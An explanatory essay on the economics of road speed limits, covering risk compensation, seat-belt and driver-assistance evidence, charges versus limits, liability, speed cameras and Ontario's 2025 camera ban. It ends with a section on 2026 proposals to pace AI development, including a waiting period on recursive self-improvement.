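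The economist Armen Alchian applied the same reasoning to making cars more dangerous, according to LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*. He suggested mounting a spear on every steering wheel, pointed at the driver's heart, and predicted that drivers would tailgate much less.

Suppose 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, 800 of them in cars and 200 on foot. A new device cuts the risk of death for people in cars by 20 percent at any given speed. If deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, the result depends on how much faster people drive:

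| Increase in speed | Deaths in cars | Deaths on foot | All deaths | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 200 | 840 | 0% |
| 2% | 693 | 216 | 909 | 43% |
| About 4.5% | 762 | 238 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 8% | 871 | 272 | 1,143 | 189% |

If drivers speed up by 2 percent, they cancel out some of the lives the device saves. At about 4.5 percent they cancel out all of them, because 38 fewer people die in cars and 38 more die on foot. At 8 percent, the device increases total deaths.

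The formula for the private optimum predicts an almost complete offset in this example. With *n* = 4, a driver whose crash costs fall by 20 percent does best to go 4.6 percent faster (0.8^(−1/5) = 1.046). But this assumes that her own death is the only crash cost she considers. If her death makes up a quarter of the total, and the device does not reduce the rest, such as a wrecked car or a prosecution, her crash costs fall by only 5 percent. She then speeds up by 1 percent, which cancels about a fifth of the saving.

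LibreTexts also gives a textbook model in which riskier driving fully offsets the safety gain. When the car becomes twice as safe, the driver doubles her driving intensity, so her accident risk stays the same. This result follows from the preferences the model assumes, and LibreTexts notes that real drivers' preferences may differ. The theory predicts some offset, but estimating its size requires data.

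### Peltzman's evidence and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman used past trends in deaths, along with economic and other variables, to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. His estimate was about the same as the actual rate.

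Peltzman's year-by-year national figures suggested that the rules had saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as the theory predicts. His comparison of different states did not show the same pattern. In a longer treatment, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) more cautiously described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

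The method's main weakness is that the whole country changed its rules at about the same time, so the result depends on a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. H. C. Joksch reconstructed the forecasting equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. In his published exchange with Peltzman, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), he also complained that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones.

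Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had included motorcyclists in the deaths outside cars. More motorcyclists will die if motorcycling becomes more popular, however people drive their cars. When Robertson accounted for cars and motorcycles separately and removed some of Peltzman's indirect measures, he found that the standards had reduced deaths in cars and left pedestrian deaths unchanged.

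Other economists also found a smaller offset than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the safety devices' protection appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still defends the theory in Peltzman and Strong's interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and says his critics dispute only the size of the effect. That is true of some critics, but Robertson thought the evidence did not support the theory at all.

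### Seat-belt laws

American states began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984. Because they acted at different times, researchers could compare many separate changes. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data on belt use and deaths from every state and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997.

In a simple comparison, more people in cars died per mile where more people wore seat belts, because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, they found that deaths in cars fell as belt use rose. The estimated benefit nearly doubled when they considered only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had caused, to about 136 lives saved for each additional percentage point of use.

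Cohen and Einav tested for risk compensation by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom seat belts can affect only by changing how people drive. Belt use had no statistically significant effect on these deaths. They could reproduce some earlier findings of risk compensation, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for people's tendency to wear belts where driving is dangerous.

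If drivers followed the private-optimum formula and thought only of their own deaths, belt laws would have caused an easily detectable rise in deaths outside cars. Laboratory evidence suggested that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of front-seat deaths. A 45 percent cut in risk would lead a newly belted driver to go about 13 percent faster, which would make her 61 percent more dangerous to pedestrians. Primary laws, which let the police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, so deaths outside cars should have risen by about 13 percent.

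Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and newer statistical methods. Primary seatbelt laws cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent. The reduction was larger four or more years after a law took effect than in the first year, so drivers do not seem to have gradually offset the benefit by taking more risk. In most versions of the analysis, deaths among people outside cars hardly changed.

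Some states switched to primary seat-belt laws from weaker ones, under which police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after the switch in three of four analyses, as they would if belted drivers took more risks. The main estimates, which count each state equally, do not show this rise.

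The laws also saved fewer people in cars than the federal government expected. It estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Faster driving could explain part of the difference. The estimates may also differ because cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and they already had fewer serious crashes. The second explanation fits the pedestrian figures better, since drivers who sped up would have endangered people outside the car too.

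### Driver-assistance systems

Seat belts protect people in a crash, whereas newer systems are designed to prevent one by braking automatically or warning the driver. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studied the cars registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and compared versions of the same model that gained these systems at different times. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, for example, got them in the 2015 model year and the middle version in 2018, while the cheapest did not get them during the period.

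The systems reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14 percent, fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third, and accidents involving several vehicles by 11 percent. These figures come from ordinary roads, so they already include the effect of any extra risk drivers took. That extra risk did not cancel out the whole benefit for these accidents, but the figures do not show how much of the benefit, if any, it cancelled out.

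For fatal accidents involving several vehicles, the result could be anything from a 22 percent fall to a 28 percent rise. The evidence is therefore weakest for accidents in which a driver who takes more risk may kill someone in another car.

Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025), in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, measured drivers' behaviour directly from data recorded by a large manufacturer's cars. Warnings that require an immediate reaction, because the car is leaving its lane or about to hit something, increased speeding by 5.3 percent and hard braking by 5.7 percent. Blind-spot warnings reduced speeding by 9.3 percent and hard braking by 6.8 percent. Both the increases and the reductions grew over time.

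The researchers suggest that a blind-spot warning gives the driver time to think about what she is doing and learn from it, while an urgent alarm only triggers a reflex. In *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, Collier reports Agarwal's idea of repeating a lane warning after the danger has passed, so the driver can reconsider.

Urgent warnings added little risk compared with their benefit. Yang and colleagues calculate that the extra speeding and the extra hard braking each reduced the safety benefit by about 1.7 percent. New Atlas reports that even with these changes in behaviour, urgent warnings cut collisions by 15 percent and blind-spot warnings cut them by 19 percent.

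Drivers may offset more of the safety benefit of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for the car ahead, because it makes speeding easier. Insurance Journal (2021) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of 40 Boston-area drivers over four weeks. The study's lead author, Sam Monfort, warned that drivers might cancel out the system's benefits by misusing it. But the researchers calculated crash risk from the drivers' behaviour instead of counting crashes, and they could not say how much the system's quicker braking would make up for speeding.

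### When the offset should be large

Some psychologists expect the offset to be complete in the long run. Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they reach it, a theory called risk homeostasis. If this is right, the accident rate per hour on the road should not depend, over time, on how safe the cars or roads are (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011).

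American data are hard to reconcile with the theory that drivers adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a target level. LibreTexts reports that deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017. Average speed would have had to rise by 48 percent to keep the death rate per hour the same. The theory could still hold if Americans now want less risk than they did in 1994, but it predicts very little if the target can change whenever the death rate does.

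The evidence as a whole supports the view that drivers offset part of the benefit of safety rules by taking more risk, but usually only a small part. For seat-belt laws, the offset is often too small to detect. Later work on belts or driver assistance gives little support to Peltzman's conclusion that the offset is complete, although Maheshri and colleagues cite Winston's earlier research, in which riskier driving reduced the benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes.

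Drivers can respond only to protection they notice. A driver fastens a belt on every trip and hears every alarm, but she may not know that her steering column is designed to absorb the force of a crash. Peltzman concluded that riskier driving completely offset the combined benefit of both kinds of device. For that to be true, drivers would have had to overreact to the devices they noticed to make up for the ones they didn't.

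The offset should also be larger when risk brings a large reward. A racing driver can win a race by taking a risk that would save a commuter only a few seconds. A 2010 study cited by the Fraser Institute found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race rose.

Drivers have more reason to respond to added safety by taking more risk if the extra danger falls on someone else. A seat belt protects a driver but not the cyclist she may hit, so she can gain from speeding up even if the cyclist loses more than she gains. People also differ in how they respond. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) found in Israeli national records that safety systems affected speeding tickets only among drivers prone to other traffic offences.

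### Why a speed limit is different

A seat belt makes fast driving less dangerous for the driver, which gives her a reason to drive faster. A speed limit restricts fast driving itself. If the police enforce it, she cannot respond by speeding up on that road, so she could offset the limit only by taking some other kind of risk. Peltzman points out in his interview that a rule "doesn't take the basic incentive away". A driver who wanted to do 80 mph still wants to, so she may break the limit. But that is disobedience rather than offsetting behaviour, and a government can reduce it with better enforcement.

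Drivers who obey a speed limit would most plausibly offset it by paying less attention. Glancing at a phone is less dangerous at 55 mph than at 75, and driving slowly on an empty road is dull. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used accident reports and found that both aggressive and inattentive driving become more likely as conditions get safer. However, the reports covered only drivers who had crashed, so they cannot show how attentive other drivers were. Walter Kirn described the reverse effect in Montana, where he concentrated harder when there was no numerical speed limit.

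A lower limit seems unlikely to encourage longer trips, because although each mile is safer, it also takes more time. Even in the Texas study, where cars became safer without becoming slower, the distance people drove showed no clear change. Tiredness is a more realistic worry, because 100 miles takes 109 minutes at 55 mph and 92 at 65. Drivers may also make up lost time by speeding elsewhere, or switch to a faster but more dangerous road.

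These responses would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a limit. If traffic slows by 5 percent and deaths would otherwise fall by 19 percent, drivers would need to become 23 percent more dangerous in other ways. The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, on his site Science Serving Society, assesses speed limits the same way as safety devices, starting from the change in safety that would occur if nobody changed their behaviour.

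Most of the evidence on speed limits already accounts for any extra risk drivers take in response, because researchers counted actual crashes. For example, the fall in deaths on the Norwegian roads with a lower limit already reflects any increase in inattention. Counts from a single road miss danger that moves to other roads, but there was no sign of this on the faster Welsh roads in the first year or so of the 20 mph default.

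Risk compensation is therefore a weak argument against speed limits, and can even be an argument for them. In the example with 1,000 deaths, the device would have saved 160 lives, but drivers cancel out that benefit if they go about 4.5 percent faster. A limit that holds traffic to its old speed would preserve the benefit, unless drivers find other ways to take more risk.

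## Rules, prices, liability and enforcement

A speed limit slows drivers only if they expect a penalty for breaking it. A government could instead charge drivers for speed, make them pay for the harm they cause in a crash, or let insurers monitor their driving and set premiums accordingly. All three could slow drivers while leaving them more choice than a limit does.

### Charging for speed

In the earlier example, a driver who bears half the crash cost drives at 115 km/h, although the social optimum is 100. A corrective tax would charge her for the other half, which is about 1.9 cents more per kilometre at 115 than at 100. Driving at the higher speed gains her only 0.7 cents per kilometre, so she would slow to 100. A second driver, whose time is worth €40 an hour, would drive at 132 km/h without the tax. The tax would slow him to 115, which is the social optimum for him. A speed limit of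 100 would hold both drivers to 100, which is below his optimum.

A fine can work like a price. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that if the authorities catch everyone who commits a harmful act, the best fine equals the harm. People then commit the act only when they gain more than others lose. Fuel tax is already a rough charge of this kind.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman argued that economists have no general reason to prefer prices to limits, though most do. A government that knew exactly how much speed was worth to drivers could get the same result from a limit or a charge. In practice it has to guess. If it sets a limit and drivers obey, it knows how fast they will go but not how much the lost speed was worth to them. With a charge, it can't be sure how fast they will go, but it knows they won't give up more than the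 charge to slow by one more km/h.

Suppose a government expects that slowing traffic by 10 km/h is best, because slowing it by one more km/h would then cost drivers €10,000 a day in lost time and prevent €10,000 a day of harm to others. It can impose a limit that slows traffic by 10 km/h or charge drivers €10,000 a day for each km/h of speed. Slowing down then turns out to cost drivers €4,000 a day more per km/h than expected. In the first column below, each further km/h of slowing prevents €3,000 less harm than the one before and costs drivers €1,000 more. In the second, it prevents €1,000 less harm and costs €3,000 more.

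| | Harm steep, compliance cost flat | Harm flat, compliance cost steep |
|---|---|---|
| Best fall in speed, in hindsight | 9 km/h | 9 km/h |
| Fall under the limit | 10 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Fall under the charge | 6 km/h | 8.7 km/h |
| Daily loss from the limit | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Daily loss from the charge | €18,000 | about €200 |

When harm rises steeply with speed and compliance costs do not, a charge that is slightly wrong leaves traffic much too fast. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge over a limit is

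Δ = *σ*²(*C*″ + *B*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here *σ*² measures how wrong the government may be about the cost of one more unit of compliance, *C*″ is how quickly that cost rises, and *B*″ is how quickly the benefit of one more unit changes. *B*″ is negative because each further km/h of slowing prevents less harm than the last. The limit is better when *B*″ is larger in absolute value than *C*″.

For speeding, whether a limit or a charge is better depends on who gets hurt. In the cost formula used earlier, crash costs rise with the *n*th power of speed and the driver bears a share *s* of them. Under Weitzman's test, a limit is then better only if (1 − 2*s*)(*n* − 1) is greater than 2. That can't happen on a motorway where drivers bear half the crash cost or more, because their own fear of crashing already makes them respond predictably to a charge. On a street where nearly all the victims are pedestrians,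 *s* is close to zero and a limit is better if *n* is above 3. Elvik's 2009 estimate of *n* for deaths in towns was 3.0, which would make the two equally good, though his later work suggests that deaths rise more steeply with speed.

Weitzman also found that prices gain an advantage when there are many independent producers, because those who can comply cheaply then do most of the complying. This result applies to outputs that can substitute for one another, as when one factory's cleaner air makes up for another's smoke. It does not carry over to a charge for speeding, even though a road has thousands of drivers in different degrees of hurry, because one driver going slowly past a school does not make up for another speeding past it.

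Two of his other points favour limits. First, a charge works badly when complying is most burdensome at the times it does the most good, because people then pay the charge and carry on. Parents late for school, for example, are in a hurry when children are crossing the road. Second, a pass-or-fail test is often much cheaper than continuous measurement. A police officer with a radar gun can tell whether a car is above 50 km/h, whereas a charge on speed needs a meter in every car.

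### Paying after the crash

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for all the harm. If a driver spends *x* on care (including the time she loses by going slowly), has a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident and would cause harm *h*, she will choose the *x* that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is also the best choice for society. Courts more often use the negligence rule, under which she pays only if she took less care than they consider reasonable. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, shows that this rule can also produce the right amount of care, but people then do too much of the activity. A driver who always keeps to a reasonable speed pays nothing for the crashes she still causes, so she drives too many miles.

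Liability appeals to people who want the law to punish only harm, and it adapts to fog, ice and worn tyres in a way that a posted speed limit can't. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether he might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

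A driver knows how much of a hurry she is in and how good her brakes are, which favours liability for crashes over speed limits. The case for speed limits is that highway engineers know more about the road, and that the threat of liability can't deter a driver who doesn't believe she will crash.

Inability to pay is a clearer reason for regulation. A person is judgement-proof if he cannot pay for the harm he may cause, so the threat of being sued deters him too little. Shavell (2005) shows that such people take part in risky activities too often. Suppose a driver's savings and insurance come to $300,000, about 2 percent of the official American VSL. If all the harm she might do to others were deaths, liability would lower her best speed from 115 km/h to about 114. Liability works better for smaller harms, such as dented cars and broken arms, because she can pay for them.

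Whether a driver escapes a lawsuit depends on the type of harm. After most crashes the victim or his family knows who hit him, though proving how fast the car was going is harder. Courts could deal with hit-and-run drivers by raising damages for those who are caught. Shavell's rule is to divide the harm by the probability of being caught. If only three in four drivers are caught, the award is a third larger, which makes it harder for drivers to pay. Liability hardly works for pollution. Van Benthem linked faster traffic to fetal deaths, but no family could trace such a loss to a particular car.

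The best argument for liability is that it can save administrative costs. Almost every fast trip ends safely, and a liability system spends nothing on those trips, while police have to watch drivers who will never hurt anyone. But lawsuits after a crash are expensive. Shavell reports estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on legal and other costs for every dollar a victim receives.

Speeding therefore meets one condition for regulation, that drivers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Its pollution also meets a second, that they may escape being sued. The other two conditions are mixed. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that it is generally better to use both regulation and liability, because regulators don't know enough about each case and liability deters too little on its own. Drivers already face both, since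 a motorist who keeps to the limit can still be sued if she hits somebody.

### Insurance priced by monitored driving

When a driver causes a crash, her insurer usually pays for it. If the insurer can't observe how she drives, the policy weakens her reason to be careful. A premium based on age, address and past claims stays the same whether she drives home tonight at 100 km/h or 130 km/h.

An insurer that records speed through a phone or a device in the car can charge drivers for it. In Shavell's analysis, when insurers observe care and set premiums to match the expected harm, a fully insured person chooses the right amount of care. Monitored insurance then works like a corrective tax on speed, except that a company collects it. Premiums can also reflect braking, darkness and the type of road, which speed limits mostly do not.

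But an insurer charges only for harm it may have to pay for. Many American states require cover of only $25,000 to $50,000 for one person's injuries, less than half a percent of the official VSL, and no motor policy pays for the harm from roadside exhaust. The European Union requires cover in the millions of euros, so a monitored premium there could reflect much more of the danger to others. If monitoring is voluntary, careful drivers have good reason to accept it in return for a discount, but the fastest would rather keep an ordinary policy. A government could make monitoring compulsory, but it would then be recording every driver's movements, which some people would mind more than a speed limit.

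### The chance of being caught and the size of the fine

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) argued that a society should permit some offences and leave some offenders unpunished, because police and courts cost money. He assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain by it, so the chance of conviction and the punishment together deter them.

A driver who does 115 km/h instead of 100 on a 100 km trip adds about €1.85 to other people's expected crash costs. If police caught every such trip, the right fine would be €1.85. If they catch one in 1,000, it has to be about €1,850, and if they catch one in 10,000, €18,500. All three fines equally deter someone who cares only about the average cost, but the last needs far fewer police. Becker concluded that if offenders think this way, a government should cut the chance of conviction almost to zero and raise the fine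 to match. If they dislike risk, the case for rare, heavy fines is even stronger.

No country treats speeding like this. Many drivers could not pay €18,500, and Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when a punishment is very severe. A large fine for an ordinary act also seems unfair to the one driver in 10,000 who gets it. Bryan Caplan argues in a later Econlib post that voters like strict laws but hate to see them strictly enforced, so politicians pass strict laws with small punishments. He imagines the government seizing an old lady's house because she broke a regulation, and thinks people would despise the politicians responsible even if the rule saved a million lives.

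Experienced judges have long said that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory this can be true only if offenders enjoy risk, and some speeders probably do. But Erev's point about rare events suggests a simpler reason. A driver who has sped a thousand times without a ticket may behave as if she will never get one, whatever the fine. If so, a small fine for nearly every offence would slow her down more than a huge fine that is almost never imposed.

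### Why mild speeding goes unpunished

American drivers often expect the police to ignore them at 5 to 15 mph over the limit, according to the blog post *Introduce a Speed Maximum* (2024). One of Caplan's readers attributes some of this allowance to the days when speed measurement was inexact, and thinks that officials and drivers now both treat 5 mph above the posted limit as the real one. An officer who can stop only a few cars an hour also does more good by stopping the fastest.

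Once driving above the limit becomes customary, it is hard to end. If police suddenly enforced a limit of 55 mph where most people do 65, some drivers would slow down at once and others would not, and the differences in speed could be dangerous for a while. If the state raised the limit to 65 instead, many people would assume they could now do 75. Meanwhile, drivers who keep to the limit are the slowest on the road.

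The custom may also weaken respect for law. The post argues that people get used to ignoring rules, and that visitors can't tell what the real rule is. Another of Caplan's readers worries more about the police. When nearly everyone is breaking the limit, the offence no longer explains why an officer stopped one car and not the next, and the reason could be an out-of-state plate, a bumper sticker or the driver's skin colour. Nobody in the discussion offers measurements to support these arguments, or shows that people who speed become more willing to break other laws. The point about police discretion is stronger. The Montana court raised the same objection to "reasonable and prudent", and here it applies to a limit that does have a number.

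*Introduce a Speed Maximum* proposes adding a second sign, an idea borrowed from Brazil, so that a road would show both "speed limit 55" and "max 65". At first the maximum would only show drivers the speed police already tolerate. Police and cameras would then enforce it strictly, and eventually the legislature would make it the legal limit, keeping 55 as advice. The proposal trades possibly slightly faster traffic for smaller differences in speed between cars. Speed itself is a better-established danger than those differences, so the trade could lead to more deaths unless the maximum is a little below the speed police tolerate now.

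### Speed cameras and Ontario's ban

A speed camera makes a ticket nearly certain at one place, so it is a good test of whether certain punishment deters speeding. Toronto began using 50 mobile cameras in 2020, over 90 percent of them next to schools, and had 150 by 2025. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023) found that the share of drivers speeding fell from 60 to 43 percent in 30 km/h zones, from 52 to 29 percent in 40 km/h zones and from 58 to 36 percent in 50 km/h zones. Driving at 20 km/h or more over the limit fell by 87 percent, according to a City news release. In Ottawa, Global News reports, the share of drivers obeying the limit rose from 16 percent before the first cameras to 87 percent after four years.

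Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, called speed cameras a "cash grab" and said they did not slow drivers down. He preferred large signs, speed bumps and raised crosswalks, according to insauga's *Do speed camera tickets still need to be paid in Ontario?* (2025). More than 20 mayors asked him to adjust the programme instead of ending it, but the provincial legislature passed a law that banned all municipal speed cameras from 14 November 2025. The Angus Reid Institute's *Need for speed?* (2025), a poll taken the next month, found that 49 percent of Ontarians thought the ban was wrong and 38 percent thought it was right.

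The ban let researchers study the effect of removing a penalty, rather than introducing one as usual. In Brampton, a city near Toronto, the cameras kept recording speeds for a while after they stopped issuing tickets. They counted 31,581 speeding incidents in the last week of ticketing and 71,258 in the week of 16 November (CP24, 2025). Since the cameras were still there, drivers were responding to the loss of the penalty. One week is a short time, but the rise was too large and sudden for much else to explain it.

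Toronto's staff measured speeds at 104 former camera sites in the months after the ban. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) gives the share of vehicles in each band of speed, from which these totals follow:

| Posted limit | Sites | Share speeding, with cameras | Share speeding, after the ban | 11 km/h or more over, with cameras | 11 km/h or more over, after the ban |
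|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13 | 37.5% | 71.1% | 4.8% | 19.3% |
| 40 km/h | 53 | 19.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 50 km/h or more | 38 | 15.9% | 41.5% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All | 104 | 20.4% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 8.1% |

The 85th percentile speed rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. The staff had no comparison group of streets that never had cameras, but they confirmed that their new measurements agreed with the cameras' to within 1 km/h. Helmer (2026), in *Ottawa speed cameras are gone, and now speeders are back*, reports a similar change in Ottawa, where compliance at former camera sites fell from 87 to 41 percent in three months. The city lost about two thirds of a gain that had taken four years. The replacement signs ordered by the province were still going up, and they may restore some of the lost compliance.

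Percentage increases can make a rise in speeding look larger than it is. Wilson (2026), in *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500%*, reports that the number of vehicles doing at least 60 km/h on Parkside Drive rose by that much in July. Across Toronto's faster camera sites, the share of vehicles at least 16 km/h over the limit rose by 480 percent, but only from 0.5 to 2.9 percent of traffic.

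It is still unknown whether the camera ban has killed anyone. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of the previous four years. If nothing had changed, a count that high would still occur by chance roughly 15 percent of the time. Only two of the 25 collisions were within 100 metres of a former camera, so even a large rise in risk at those sites would barely change the city's total. A few years of injury records should give a clearer answer. In international research that the Region of Waterloo has cited, according to refdesk.ca, cameras were credited with cutting crashes by up to 50 percent and serious and fatal injuries by up to 44 percent, but these figures are the best results rather than typical ones.

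In a survey cited on the same page, 52 percent of Ontario drivers said they did not speed up again after passing a camera. The rest may have, so some of the benefit probably ends a few hundred metres past the camera.

The "cash grab" complaint has some merit. Toronto used the programme to pay for school crossing guards ($31.2 million) and 18 traffic officers ($3.9 million), and asked the province to replace the money when the fines stopped. A city that relies on fines has a reason to put cameras where people speed instead of where speeding is dangerous. But if a camera earns less each year because drivers slow down, it is working as its supporters promised. Speeding did fall near Toronto's schools, which a city interested only in revenue would not want. If the province was worried about the city's incentive, it could have taken the fines for itself and left the cameras running.

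### Cars that know the limit

Cars can also be designed to help drivers keep to the limit. Since 7 July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs with a camera or looks up the limit on a digital map. Manufacturers may choose whether the system responds to speeding with a sound, a vibration, a pedal that pushes back or automatic slowing. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder or can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. The law therefore requires a reminder but leaves the decision with the driver, which is closer to soft paternalism than to enforcement.

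Some American states go further, but only for the worst offenders. Since July 2026, Virginia's courts have been able to order limiters for drivers convicted of extreme speeding, and a similar law in Washington State takes effect in 2029. Limiters let people who would otherwise lose their licences keep driving to work. They also avoid the usual complaint about uniform limits, since they leave careful drivers alone. Despite its dislike of cameras, Ontario requires speed governors on lorries, and the rule survived a legal challenge on the ground that it infringed drivers' fundamental freedoms, according to the essay *Ideal enforcement*.

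Trials suggest that speed limiters work when drivers can't easily refuse them. In 2022, New York City put them in 50 of its own vehicles, driven by city employees, and reported that the vehicles kept to the limit 99 percent of the time and that hard braking fell by 36 percent. In a British trial run from the University of Leeds, 79 people drove for months with a limiter they could override. It reduced fast driving, but drivers overrode it most on the roads where it was most needed, and the people whose safety would have improved most were the most likely to override it. The European system is even easier to dismiss, so it will probably do less than either trial suggests.

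### When every breach is caught

*Ideal enforcement* distinguishes perfect enforcement, which catches every breach, from ideal enforcement, which does the most good for society. The essay cites an estimate that perfect compliance with existing traffic rules could cut road deaths by just over half. Anyone who opposes strict enforcement has to explain why such a large gain isn't worth having.

One argument for police discretion is that breaking a rule is sometimes safer than obeying it. A driver may cross a double line to avoid a cyclist who has fallen, or briefly exceed the limit while passing a tractor. Police usually overlook such cases, and an automatic system would need an exception for each. But discretion also has victims, as Caplan's reader pointed out. A bumper sticker may influence an officer but not a camera. The case for removing the officer's discretion is strong for ordinary speeding,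 because emergencies are rare and drivers can explain them afterwards. It is weaker for a device that physically stops a car from accelerating, because explaining an emergency afterwards doesn't help a driver who needed to speed up at the time.

Surveillance is a separate concern. The sensors that detect speeding could also identify people who drive unregistered cars because they can't afford to register them, and a government that wanted to follow its opponents would be tempted to use a network that records every journey. A camera that photographs only speeding cars outside a school is much less worrying than a device that reports a car's position all day.

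The posted limits may also be wrong. A legislature that expects drivers to exceed a limit by 10 km/h may post 90 when it wants them to do 100. If every car then obeys the sign, the typical driver in the earlier example travels 10 km/h below the social optimum, at a cost of only about half a cent per kilometre. But for the driver whose time is worth €40 an hour, 90 km/h is 4.2 cents per kilometre worse than 115, even after counting the extra danger. Motorway limits set with tolerance in mind should therefore rise before strict enforcement begins. A 30 km/h limit outside a school need not rise if engineers based it on the impact a child can survive, since they meant drivers to obey it.

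Fines would need the same correction. A penalty of €1,850 makes sense when police catch one trip in 1,000, but the same fine would bankrupt a driver within weeks if the car reported every trip. Officials would also have to decide what counts as one offence. *Ideal enforcement* gives the example of someone who speeds for two separate periods of 20 minutes within an hour, which could count as one offence, two or forty. A charge per kilometre would avoid this question, and the driver who would have been fined €1,850 would owe €1.85 for the trip.

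## Proposals for speed limits on AI development

In 2026 researchers, company executives and legislators began proposing speed limits on AI development, often using that term. In the full headline of *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, CBS News says the bill would enact "speed limits". The proposals would limit how quickly companies can make AI programs more capable, not how fast the programs answer questions.

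Companies train an AI model by adjusting a program on huge amounts of data until it performs well. Training can take months of computing power, or compute, from thousands of specialised chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far.

Companies also use their finished models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build more capable successors. If each new model is better at this work than the last, progress could keep getting faster.

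AI has begun to help improve AI. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models at the AI company Anthropic were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. But people still choose most of the problems and check the results, and no model can yet build its successor alone.

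Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without stopping them. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine to a car going 65 mph, at least until someone can switch the engine off.

### The staff letter and Amodei's waiting period

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI development. The letter set no limit. A later bill from Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would provide one of the tools the letter called for. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to track how far AI systems develop their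 successors on their own. The center's evaluators could ask companies for their own figures.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea two months after the letter, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

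Amodei was more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also put "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model, a company could not use it to help build more capable ones. Finally, the law would pace the frontier more generally by letting a company pass certain capability thresholds only if its safety measures were good enough.

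Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that slows a nuclear reactor. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one makes research 10 percent faster than the one before. With a 60-day wait, its researchers always work with the previous model, so research goes about 9 percent slower than it would without the wait. If each model makes research 50 percent faster, the wait slows research by a third. The wait therefore has little effect while progress is gradual and much more when each model is a big jump, which is when supporters most want to slow development.

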